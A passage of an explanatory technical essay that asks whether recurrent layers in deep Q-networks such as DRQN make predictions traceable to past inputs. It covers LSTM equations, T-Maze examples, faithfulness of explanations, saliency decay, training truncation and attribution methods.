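# Do recurrent layers make a deep Q-network's predictions traceable to past inputs?

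## What a recurrent Q-network is and what "traceable" can mean

A deep recurrent Q-network is a neural network that chooses actions by estimating how much reward each will bring, and that carries a memory of earlier inputs from one step to the next. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The memory helps when a single input lacks important information. For example, a still picture of a ball in flight does not show which way the ball is moving. Some papers also say or imply that, because the network's estimates depend on a sequence of past inputs, a person can explain an estimate by pointing to the pattern over time that produced it. Whether that follows depends on what the recurrent layer computes and on what it means to trace a prediction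 back to its inputs.

### Q-learning and partial observability

Q-learning assigns a number Q(s, a) to each action a in each state s of the environment. This number, the Q-value, estimates the discounted future reward from taking the action now and acting well afterwards. "Discounted" means that a reward one step away counts for a fraction γ of its face value, a reward two steps away for γ², and so on. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm corrects its estimate:

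$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the difference between a new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. The learning rate α sets how much of this error each update removes. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its choice depends on the differences between Q-values. Explaining why all the Q-values are high at a given moment therefore doesn't explain why the agent chose one action over another. The difference between the Q-values of two actions, usually the best and the runner-up, is called the action gap.

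Video games have far too many states for a table with one entry per state and action, so a deep Q-network (DQN) computes the Q-values from the pixels on the screen. Training adjusts its weights to shrink the squared error of the same update. This assumes that the input contains everything the agent needs to choose well. When it doesn't, the problem is partially observable. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015), which introduced the recurrent version, points out that a Q-value computed from the observation can then be arbitrarily far from the Q-value of the true state. Its example is Pong, where one screen shows the ball's position but not its velocity. DQN addresses this with frame stacking, which uses the last four screens as the input. Hausknecht and Stone could identify no game among the 49 Atari games in the original DQN experiments that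 remained partially observable given four frames. But an event five frames back is still outside the input, whatever the network's weights are.

In general, then, the Q-value depends on the history, the sequence of observations and actions up to the present step. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write it as Q(η, a), where η is the history, and the recursion keeps its form:

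$$Q(\eta,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\eta',a') \,\middle|\, \eta, a\right]$$

Here η′ is the history with the latest action and observation added. Histories grow without limit, but an agent can in principle summarize them with the belief, the probability distribution over the environment's true state given the history. Two histories that lead to the same belief have the same Q-values for every action. The agent can compute each new belief from the previous belief, the last action and the new observation, so it need not store the history. However, this update requires a model of the environment and is generally intractable when the state space is large or continuous. A recurrent network learns a substitute from experience. It keeps a hidden state, a vector that it updates at each step from its previous value and the new input.

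### The DRQN, layer by layer

Hausknecht and Stone changed DQN as little as possible to isolate the effect of recurrence. Their network, the DRQN, takes one frame of 84 × 84 pixels at a time. The first convolutional layer slides 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels across the frame in steps of four and produces 32 maps of 20 × 20 values. The second layer applies 64 filters of 4 × 4 in steps of two and produces 64 maps of 9 × 9. The third applies 64 filters of 3 × 3 in steps of one and produces 64 maps of 7 × 7, or 3,136 numbers. After each of these layers, a rectifier sets negative values to zero. DRQN then replaces DQN's fully connected layer of 512 units with 512 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, and a final linear layer turns their outputs into one Q-value for each of 18 actions. The convolutional layers process each frame in isolation, so any information in the Q-values about motion or earlier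 frames comes through the LSTM.

Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out the standard equations. Without the optional "peephole" connections from the cell to the gates, an LSTM layer with input x_t and previous output y_{t−1} computes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + R_z y_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{candidate content}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i y_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
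f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f y_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o y_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
c_t &= z_t \odot i_t + c_{t-1} \odot f_t && \text{cell}\\
y_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t && \text{output}
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices W and R and the vectors b are weights learned in training. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The cell c_t stores content from step to step. The input gate controls how much of the candidate content enters the cell, and the forget gate controls how much of the old content stays. If the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell keeps its content unchanged forever, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. The output gate controls how much of the cell reaches the rest of the network at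 the current step, so a cell can hold something for a long time without affecting the current Q-values. For tracing, the relevant hidden state is the cell and the output together, which in DRQN amount to 1,024 numbers.

All three gates depend on the current input and the previous output, so a new frame can both add content and change how much of the older content survives.

### What Hausknecht and Stone claimed, and what they found

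They claimed that the design copes with missing information, but did not claim that it is explainable. They did publish pictures of the frame sequences that most strongly activate three of the LSTM units, but as evidence that the layer integrates information over time.

For the main test, Hausknecht and Stone built Flickering Pong, in which the screen goes blank at each step with probability 0.5, so a player must combine several frames to work out where the ball is and where it is heading. The network needs at least two visible frames to compute a velocity. A stack of four contains fewer than two in 5 cases out of 16, or about 31 per cent, and a stack of ten does in about 1 per cent. Even so, a ten-frame DQN struggled to reach positive scores, while DRQN, which received one frame per step and trained over windows of the same ten steps, regularly scored above 10 out of a possible 21. The ten-frame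 DQN nearly always had the information in its input but made poorer use of it.

Pong was the exception. The table gives Hausknecht and Stone's average scores for nine standard games, and for flickering versions of those nine games and Pong.

| Game | DRQN, standard | DQN, standard | DRQN, flickering | DQN, flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1020 | 1070 | 1032 | 1010 |
| Beam Rider | 3269 | 6923 | 618 | 1685.6 |
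| Bowling | 62 | 72 | 65.5 | 57.3 |
| Centipede | 3534 | 3653 | 4319.2 | 5268.1 |
| Chopper Command | 2070 | 1460 | 1330 | 1450 |
| Double Dunk | −2 | −10 | −14 | −16.2 |
| Frostbite | 2875 | 519 | 414 | 436 |
| Ice Hockey | −4.4 | −3.5 | −5.4 | −4.2 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2048 | 2363 | 1739 | 1824 |
| Pong | – | – | 12.1 | −9.9 |

On the standard games, only two differences were statistically significant. DRQN scored higher than DQN on Frostbite (2875 to 519) and lower on Beam Rider (3269 to 6923). With flickering screens, DRQN did better on Pong and again did worse on Beam Rider, and its lead on Frostbite disappeared. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence is a workable alternative to stacking frames but has no systematic advantage over a stack with the same length of history. They did find a more general benefit when they trained both networks on normal games and then tested them with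 flickering screens. DRQN kept a larger share of its score at every level of flicker.

The Pong result establishes that the Q-values depend on earlier frames, since a network without memory could not play that well with half its screens blank. But we can't tell from these scores which frames mattered for a given move, or how they influenced it.

### The T-Maze

Atari games are poor tests of traceability, because nobody can say in advance which past frame should matter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), Bakker devised a much smaller task in which the input that matters is known. He used it to test an early recurrent value network, an LSTM trained with a relative of Q-learning. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a road sign shows whether the goal lies north or south of the junction at the other end. The corridor cells all look the same, and the junction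 looks the same wherever the goal is, so the agent has to remember the sign. The correct turn earns a reward of 4 and the wrong one −0.1. Bakker varied the corridor's length from 5 to 70 steps and trained ten networks at each length. The LSTM succeeded in all ten runs at lengths up to 50, and less often beyond that.

Researchers still use the T-Maze. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes one with a hallway of ten cells. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent Q-networks on a T-Maze with the DRQN algorithm. In their version, the agent receives one of four observations (Up, Down, Corridor, Junction), bumping into a wall carries a penalty of 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.98. Their networks also take the previous action as an input, which the original DRQN does not.

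These rules determine the exact Q-values. If the sign reads Up, turning up at the junction has a Q-value of 4 and turning down has a Q-value of −0.1, a difference of 4.1. An agent without memory has to give both turns the same value, the average of 1.95, so it can only guess. An agent with a four-frame stack also has to guess once the corridor has more than three steps.

In the first cell of a corridor of length 50, going on has a Q-value of about 1.49 and turning back about 1.43, whichever way the sign pointed, because an agent that will turn correctly at the junction can expect the same return in both mazes. The sign therefore has no effect on the correct Q-values until the junction, but the hidden state must carry it through every cell on the way. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a matching result in recurrent networks trained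 by imitation rather than Q-learning. With R possible signs, every successful network carried at least log₂ R bits through the corridor (one bit for two signs) and none after the junction.

### Four things "traceable" can mean

The weakest sense of "traceable" is dependence, which means that the output changes when some past input changes. If we replace Up with Down at the start of the T-Maze, a trained network's Q-values for the two turns should swap fifty steps later. We can test this without knowing how the network works internally.

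Attribution further requires a score for each past observation that gives its correct share of the output. In the T-Maze, the whole 4.1-point difference between the two turns seems attributable to the sign, because without it the turns are worth the same. The sign's share of a single Q-value is less clear because it depends on the baseline. Of the 4 points for turning up, the sign accounts for 2.05 if the baseline is the average of 1.95, but another baseline would give a different amount.

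"Traceable" might instead mean that the memory is readable, so that someone can inspect the hidden state halfway down the corridor and tell which sign the agent passed. This concerns what the network stores, which may include information it never uses.

The most demanding sense of "traceable" requires a known mechanism. We must be able to explain how the network stored the sign in its hidden state, kept it there and used it to choose an action, and changing the hidden state must have the effects our explanation implies. For example, if we think a certain pattern in the hidden state represents Up, replacing it with the pattern for Down should make the agent go down.

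An attribution, a reading of the memory and an account of the mechanism are all explanations, and any of them can be wrong. A correct explanation is usually called faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the T-Maze, an agent with no memory that always turns up will be right in half of all episodes, and in each of those "it turned up because the sign said Up" is a plausible explanation but a false one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs.

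Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing tests of natural language explanations examine only a model's outputs, and so measure whether those outputs agree with one another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions. Both papers deal with language models, but the difficulty is general and is a good reason to value tasks where the answer is known beforehand.

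A recurrent layer lets a Q-network's predictions depend on past inputs, but this dependence alone does not explain the predictions. Even an LSTM with random weights has outputs that depend on its past inputs. The outputs of a DQN that takes four frames as input also depend on past frames, without a recurrent layer.

Even in a well-trained network, showing that a prediction depends on an input does not settle the attribution. Suppose the network keeps the sign in a cell whose forget gate stays open only as long as each new observation reads Corridor. Deleting the sign would change the agent's turn, but so might deleting any one of the corridor observations, which carry no information about the goal, so it is unclear how much credit they should get. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heat-maps, the usual format for attribution scores, assume that the parts of the input contribute independently.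 Gates that multiply one input's trace by a function of another break that assumption. Dependence reveals even less about the memory and the mechanism, because swapping the sign and watching the turn would give the same result whether the bit sat in one cell or was spread across all 1,024 numbers. Memory does not imply dependence either, since in mid-corridor the hidden state must contain the sign even though the correct Q-values do not depend on it.

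*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, mentions recurrent networks as an architecture for sequential or partially observable problems. It counts hierarchical policies, rules, decision trees, graphs, equations and programs as understandable by their form, but places recurrent policies among those that other methods set out to explain. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) changes the LSTM's gates and connections to make explanations more straightforward, which suggests that the standard layer does not already provide straightforward explanations.

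None of this proves that a given recurrent Q-network cannot be traced in the stronger senses, but the burden of proof is on whoever says that it can. Jacovi and Goldberg write, "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." Their precedent was attention mechanisms, which assign visible weights to the parts of an input. Researchers had taken these mechanisms to be interpretable by design, until later tests cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful.

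## What the architecture and training imply

An LSTM's equations and training procedure partly determine what tracing a Q-value back to past inputs can show. The simplest form of saliency is the derivative of the Q-value with respect to an earlier input, which measures how fast the Q-value changes as that input changes slightly.

### The derivative through the memory

Let h_t be the hidden state after step t, with the cell and the output together, and let x_{t−k} be the LSTM's input k steps earlier. If all later inputs stay the same, x_{t−k} can affect the present Q-value only by changing h_{t−k}, which changes h_{t−k+1}, and so on up to h_t. The chain rule turns this into a product, with the latest step on the left:

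$$\frac{\partial Q_t(a)}{\partial x_{t-k}} = \frac{\partial Q_t(a)}{\partial h_t}\left(\prod_{i=t-k+1}^{t}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_{t-k}}{\partial x_{t-k}}$$

The rightmost factor describes how the input entered the hidden state, and the leftmost describes how the Q-value depends on the present state. Each factor in between is a Jacobian, a matrix containing the derivative of every number in the new state with respect to every number in the old one. In DRQN each Jacobian is 1,024 by 1,024, and there are 20 of them between the Q-value and an input from 20 steps back.

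*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) analyses this product of Jacobians for a simple recurrent network without gates. If every Jacobian scales a small change by at most a factor η < 1, the effect of an input k steps back shrinks at least as fast as η^k. The product can also grow exponentially, in which case a tiny change to an early input makes a large difference later.

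The LSTM adds a more direct route through its cell. If we hold the gates and the candidate content fixed, each step simply multiplies the old content by the forget gate. Over k steps, the forget gates multiply:

$$\left.\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-k}}\right|_{\text{direct}} = \prod_{i=t-k+1}^{t} f_i$$

Each of the 512 cells has its own product. Over time, small differences between gates lead to very large differences between these products, as the table shows for gates with constant values.

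| Forget gate | Share left after 20 steps | Share left after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | about one millionth | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

A gate whose weighted inputs and bias sum to zero has the value 0.5. To reach 0.99, the sum has to be about 4.6.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) worked through the derivative for LSTM classifiers in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They argue that if the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix is below 1, the terms containing those weights shrink toward zero over many steps, so the forget gate controls how much saliency remains. They also measured the resulting failures. Their reduced formula exaggerates the decay because it also applies the output gate and the slope of tanh at every step. Along the direct route through the cell, those two factors apply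 only once, when the network reads the cell at the end.

The forget gates alone don't give the attribution, because the LSTM's previous output also feeds into all three gates and the candidate content. Each step's Jacobian is therefore the sum of a direct part and an indirect part. Multiplying 20 of these sums gives 2²⁰ terms, a little over a million, and only one of them contains just the direct parts. The other terms can add to it or cancel it. The gates also depend on the inputs, so any derivative applies only to the history for which it was computed. The same cell may keep 99 per cent of its content per step in one episode and half in another.

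### Small derivatives and large influences

A derivative measures the effect of tiny changes, and a memory can be insensitive to tiny changes because it is reliable. Suppose a memory unit has the update s_t = tanh(3s_{t−1} + u_t), where u_t is the input. It starts at 0, receives +1 if the sign in the T-Maze reads Up or −1 if it reads Down, and then receives 0 for 20 steps. The unit settles near 0.995 after Up and near −0.995 after Down. Around either value, each step multiplies a small disturbance by about 0.03, so the derivative of the final state with respect to the sign is about 10⁻³⁰. Derivative-based saliency would therefore assign almost no importance to the sign, even though replacing Up with Down moves the final state from one end of the unit's range to the other.

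*Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) describes the general case. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system moves towards from anywhere in a surrounding region, called the basin of attraction. A system with two point attractors can store one bit indefinitely by staying in one basin or the other, but its sensitivity to small changes decays to zero.

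Saturated gates have a similar effect within a single step. A gate with a total input of 8 has a value of 0.9997 and a slope of about 0.0003, so a slight change to that input hardly moves it. But an observation that brings the total to −8 closes the gate almost completely. The large change is the relevant one in the T-Maze, because the sign reads either Up or Down, with no values in between.

In some networks, a vanishing derivative does mean that the early input has been forgotten. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues, 2019) identifies these networks by whether they are contractive, meaning that each step brings any two hidden states closer together by at least a fixed proportion. In a contractive network, even large differences die out, and the state ends up in the same place wherever it started. A network with several attractors is not contractive,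 and can keep information about an early input even after the derivative with respect to that input has vanished. To tell these cases apart, we have to replace the early input outright and see whether the Q-values change.

This distinction applies to recurrent Q-networks too. Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021), in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, trained recurrent networks on several memory tasks, including the T-Maze with the DRQN algorithm. Most standard networks had a single stable state before training, and learned tasks that require long memory only once the number of stable states grew. The researchers counted these states by starting the network from different histories, feeding it the same constant input, and checking which hidden states ended up within 0.0001 of each other. If a recurrent Q-network remembers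 the sign by settling into one of several stable states, that settling should also make its derivative with respect to the sign small.

### Many histories, one hidden state

The convergence that protects a memory also discards information. An agent in the T-Maze can walk straight to the tenth cell or take three steps back along the way. Both histories put it in the same cell with the same sign to remember, so their Q-values are identical from then on, and a network can give them the same hidden state and still predict those values correctly. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that, in general, the correct Q-values depend on the history only through the belief, which is a reason to compress the history. Their deterministic maze of length 50 has 102 non-terminal states, but the number of possible histories is unlimited.

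Some different input histories must produce the same hidden state in DRQN. The hidden state consists of 1,024 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 32 bits each, while a single frame of 84 × 84 pixels with 256 shades of grey takes 56,448 bits. Real game screens are repetitive and need far fewer bits, but a state of fixed size still cannot be different for every possible history. Someone who has only the hidden state therefore cannot in general work out which inputs produced it. For example, they might be able to tell that the sign read Up, but not whether the agent hesitated on the way.

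Anyone who recorded the history can still attribute a prediction to past inputs. They can rerun the network from the start of the episode with one observation changed, or compute the product of Jacobians along the recorded sequence. Both methods need the recording as well as the weights, because the recurrent layer does not keep a log of past inputs or track which input each stored number came from.

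Frame stacking makes predictions easier to trace to past inputs. In a DQN with four stacked frames, each frame is a separate input with its own weights in the first layer. All four frames pass through the same number of layers to reach the Q-values, so the gradient for the oldest frame is not a longer product than the gradient for the newest. We can test the effect of one frame by replacing it and running the network once, whereas a recurrent network has to process every later frame again.

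Stacking frames keeps them separate as inputs, but their contributions to the prediction still mix, because the first layer adds up the weighted frames and later layers work on the result. Hausknecht and Stone found that in their ten-frame DQN for Pong, filters in the second convolutional layer began to respond to the ball moving in particular directions. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so how to divide the credit between two frames is partly a matter of convention. Stacking makes past inputs accessible, but it limits the network to a short memory and doesn't settle how much each frame contributed.

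### Explaining a value and explaining a choice

In the T-Maze corridor, the network must remember the first observation (Up or Down), although it changes neither the best Q-value nor the best action there. At the junction, replacing Up with Down leaves the best Q-value at 4, because one of the turns always leads to the goal. But the Q-value of turning up minus that of turning down changes from 4.1 to −4.1, which reverses the choice. An attribution for the best Q-value would therefore give the first observation no credit at the junction, even though it determines the correct turn, while an attribution for the difference would give it all the credit.

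The opposite error occurs when an input changes all the Q-values by the same amount. Suppose an agent can go left, stay or go right, and its history contains two observations, A and B. The table gives the Q-values before and after changing each observation.

| History | Left | Stay | Right | Left minus Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| A changed | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 0.4 |
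| B changed | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.1 | −0.1 |

Changing observation A adds 3 to every Q-value, so the agent still goes left. Changing observation B adds only 0.5 to the Q-value for staying, but the agent then stays instead of going left. Scoring the observations by their effect on the Q-values would rank A far above B, even though changing A doesn't affect the choice. A might show a large bonus that the agent will collect whatever it does next.

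The remedy is simple to state for DRQN because its last layer is linear. The Q-value of action a is w_a · y_t + b_a, where y_t is the LSTM's output and w_a and b_a are the weights and bias for that action. The action gap between a and b therefore has the derivative

$$\frac{\partial\,[Q_t(a)-Q_t(b)]}{\partial x_{t-k}} = (w_a-w_b)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_{t-k}}$$

The long chain through the memory is the same for every action, and only the short final factor differs. If an input shifts y_t in a direction that all the actions weight equally, every Q-value changes by the same amount and the choice of action stays the same.

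*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in chess. Removing the white queen from one position changes the expected outcome of every move, so two earlier saliency methods marked the queen as important, although it played no part in the tactic that the engine had found. The paper's method converts the Q-values into shares with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each Q-value by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves the shares unchanged. In the example above, the share for going left is 0.48 both in the original history and after the change to A, but 0.40 after the change to B. The method also gives a lower score to a feature if removing it changes how the other moves compare with one another.

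Forty chess players attempted fifteen puzzles. They solved 57 per cent without a saliency map, 72 per cent with a map from the new method, and only 41 and 25 per cent with maps from the two older methods. These figures measure how much the maps helped people, not how faithful the maps were, and the inputs were pieces on the current board rather than past observations. But the same problem can arise in a recurrent Q-network, because an attribution method that explains a single Q-value can be correct about that value and still give the wrong reason for the action.

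### Influence through actions and the environment

A past observation can also affect the present Q-values without passing through the network's memory. It may have led the agent to take an action that changed the environment and therefore what the agent sees now. For example, in a T-Maze whose corridor has two lanes, an agent might take the upper lane if the sign reads Up and the lower lane if it reads Down. If the agent can see which lane it is in, it can turn correctly at the junction without memory, because its lane preserves the information from the sign.

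The product of Jacobians omits this route because it treats all later inputs as fixed. A test that alters one observation in a recorded history and keeps the rest omits it for the same reason. In the two-lane maze, both methods would show no influence of the sign on a memoryless agent's Q-values at the junction. Changing the sign and letting the agent play the episode again captures both routes but cannot separate them, and in a random environment the two episodes may also diverge by chance. Differentiating through the actions does not solve the problem either, because the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change to the Q-values usually leaves that action the same.

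The two routes overlap in networks that take the previous action as an input, as those of Lambrechts and colleagues do. In these networks, an early observation can influence an action, which then enters the memory directly at the next step. If we alter the observation and keep the recorded actions, we also produce a history that the agent might never have generated. A network that takes the lane matching the sign has little or no experience of an Up sign followed by the lower lane, so we may learn little about how it normally works from its Q-values for that history.

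A Q-value can depend on the observation from 30 steps ago either through the recurrent layer's memory or through that observation's effect on later inputs. Only the route through memory is relevant to the claim that a recurrent layer makes predictions traceable, and a test has to hold the later inputs fixed to isolate it. Someone investigating why an agent ended up in a bad situation will usually want the effect of both routes.

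### What the Q-value predicts

Even a perfect trace to past inputs would not show which future rewards a Q-value predicts, because a Q-value combines all expected future rewards into one number. In a T-Maze cell 50 moves from the junction, for example, continuing toward the junction has a Q-value of about 1.46. This represents a reward of 4 that arrives 50 steps later, discounted by a factor of 0.98 per step, but an immediate reward of 1.46 followed by nothing would give the same Q-value.

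Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, address this missing half. Their method, Temporal Policy Decomposition, splits a Q-value by the time at which the rewards are due:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{h}\,O^{\pi}_{h}(s,a)$$

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and O_h is the agent's expected reward h steps from now. The method learns a separate value estimate for the rewards over each horizon (the next step, the next two steps, and so on). Subtracting one estimate from the next and undoing the discount gives the expected reward at a single step. The same procedure works for events, with O_h as the probability that the event happens at step h.

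In the main example, a taxi must pick up a passenger and deliver them before it runs out of fuel, and traffic sometimes delays it. With 10 units of fuel, the decomposition shows a high probability of picking up the passenger at steps 4 to 5 and dropping them off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it shows refuelling between steps 4 and 12, and the pickup and drop-off only from step 18. The method can also compare two actions from the same state and show when their expected rewards begin to differ, which explains a choice in terms of its consequences.

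Ruggeri and colleagues checked the predictions against exact calculations. The mean squared errors for the event probabilities were all below 0.001, but the largest single errors averaged between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions the policy chose and reached 0.78 for actions it did not choose. The errors for unchosen actions matter because the comparisons rely on those predictions.

The taxi agent serves as a contrast here. It used a table of Q-values and observed the full state, so it had no recurrent network or memory. Explaining a Q-value in terms of "temporal patterns" could refer to the past inputs the network used or to the future rewards it estimates, and a recurrent layer concerns only the past inputs. The network still outputs a single number for each action, which doesn't show when the rewards are expected. In principle, one could train a recurrent network with an output for each horizon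 and then trace each output to past observations, but the separate outputs would be an addition to the Q-network rather than a property of its memory.

### How training limits what the memory learns

The Jacobian product also affects training. To adjust the weights that store an observation, training needs an error signal from the later step where that observation matters, and this signal passes back through the same chain of Jacobians. With forget gates at 0.5, about a millionth of the signal remains after 20 steps on the direct route. In practice, training usually cuts off the chain much earlier.

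Hausknecht and Stone trained DRQN by backpropagation through time, unrolling the network into ten copies, one per time step, and sending the error back through all ten. For each update, they drew an episode from the replay memory, a store of past experience, started at a random point in it and set the hidden state to zero. They note that this zeroing makes it harder for the LSTM to learn functions that span more than the ten unrolled steps.

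In a T-Maze with a 50-step corridor, no ten-step window contains both the sign and the junction. From a zero state, a window that ends at the junction looks the same whichever way the sign pointed, so training can at best give both turns their average value of 1.95. Windows inside the corridor don't train the network to store the sign, because the correct Q-values there are the same for both signs. The network can learn to store it only if the error at the junction is backpropagated to the step where the sign appeared.

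Hausknecht and Stone also tried sequential updates, which go through an episode from its beginning and carry the hidden state forward. This removes one of the two limits, because information from long ago can now be in the state when the network reaches the junction, and training can teach the network to use it. But the error signal still stops at the edge of the unrolled window, so it cannot improve how the network stored that information. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), which concerns recurrent agents trained by a different method, gives the same reason for not learning the initial hidden state, noting that truncated gradients never reach it. Hausknecht and Stone found that the two kinds of update performed similarly in their games, and they used random updates for all their reported results.

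A network trained on ten-step sequences can remember more than ten steps when it plays. A forget gate that training has pushed to 0.99 keeps retaining content after the tenth step, and Hausknecht and Stone cite earlier evidence that LSTMs can generalize to longer sequences than they were trained on. This complicates tracing because the Q-values may depend on an observation from 40 steps ago only because nothing erased it, and training never tested whether that dependence was useful. An attribution could correctly identify such an influence, and a reader could still mistake it for a learned pattern.

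The best-known improvement on this procedure is R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN), introduced in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski et al., 2019). It replaces the zero start in two ways. The agent stores its hidden state with each sequence of experience, and training later starts from this stored state. Training also runs the network over earlier observations, called the burn-in, before the part of the sequence on which it updates the weights. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) uses both, starting the burn-in from the stored state.

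*Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) gives the original settings as a burn-in of 40 steps and a main sequence of 80. The table shows what the memory can learn under each procedure.

| Procedure | Hidden state at the start | Oldest information a Q-value can use in training | Longest reach of the error signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRQN, random updates | Zero | Start of the ten-step window | Ten-step window |
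| DRQN, sequential updates | Carried forward | Start of the episode | Ten-step window |
| R2D2, burn-in from zero | Rebuilt from 40 observations | Start of the burn-in | 80-step main sequence |
| R2D2, stored state and burn-in | Stored, then updated over 40 observations | Start of the episode, through the stored state | 80-step main sequence |

The burn-in gives the network a realistic starting state, but it doesn't lengthen the span over which the network can learn to store information, because the updates apply only to the main sequence. A 50-step T-Maze fits into an 80-step sequence. With a 100-step corridor, an error at the junction would again be unable to propagate back to the sign, though a stored state might still carry information about it.

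The number of past observations used in training is largely limited by computation. With R2D2's settings, one batch requires 15,360 passes through the convolutional layers to update 5,120 Q-values. When Clark and colleagues trained an ordinary LSTM for comparison, they gave it only 20 past observations, because the 160 they wanted would have taken more than 300 hours. Their own design reaches 160 by passing the older frames through a fixed, pretrained image network, whose outputs can be computed once and stored. The LSTM's output goes through a further layer and then multiplies the features of the current frame. The effect of a past frame therefore depends on the current frame, and the Q-value is not a sum of separate contributions from past and present.

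The network's weights change during training, so a stored state gradually stops matching what the current network would compute from the same observations. Kapturowski and colleagues call this recurrent state staleness. The burn-in lets the current weights partly correct the state, and a longer burn-in corrects more but takes more computation. The harm from staleness seems to vary. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried refreshing the stored states with gradient information and found little difference from leaving them stale.

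The stale state makes predictions harder to trace, even if it does not lower the score. It summarizes observations that may lie outside the stored sequence, and it was produced by an earlier set of weights. An attribution computed on a replayed sequence of 120 observations can therefore miss part of what determined the Q-value. Including that part requires running the current network over every step from the start of the episode.

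## Attribution tests on sequences with a known answer

To test whether an attribution is correct, researchers build sequences in which they know which steps matter. Typically they fill a sequence with random noise and add a signal at certain steps, so that only those steps carry information about the correct output. They train a network on many such sequences, compute an attribution, and check whether the high scores fall on the steps with the signal. The main experiments of this kind used recurrent networks that classify sequences or predict a sum or a game's final score, not recurrent Q-networks.

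### How the methods assign credit

An attribution method explains one number, S, that the network computes from the inputs x₁ to x_T. In a classifier, S is usually the score of one class. If the aim is to explain a Q-network's choice of action, S should be the action gap.

Gradient saliency scores each input by the size of the derivative, |∂S/∂x_t|, and needs no baseline. A common variant multiplies the derivative by the input.

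Integrated gradients average the derivative along a straight path from a baseline sequence X̄ to the actual sequence X. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, give the formula as

$$R_t=(x_t-\bar x_t)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S(\bar X+\alpha(X-\bar X))}{\partial x_t}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to S(X) − S(X̄), so they depend on the baseline, which is often all zeros. The memory unit described earlier settles near 0.995 after an Up sign and near −0.995 after a Down sign, and its plain gradient with respect to the sign was about 10⁻³⁰. With a baseline of 0, the exact integral gives the sign a score of 0.995, and with the Down sign as the baseline it gives 1.99. But software estimates the integral from a limited number of points, and nearly all of the change from 0 to 0.995 happens while α is within a few billionths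 of zero. Fifty evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 would miss this change and give a score near zero.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the inputs. For a weighted sum, each unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon_k+\sum_{j'}a_{j'}w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

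Here a_j is the unit's activation, w_jk is its weight, and ε_k is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero. The LSTM's gates multiply instead of adding, so the user's main choice is how to divide a product's relevance between the gate and the signal it controls.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Applied to a sequence of m steps, the method removes steps in every possible combination and averages how much S changes when step t comes back:

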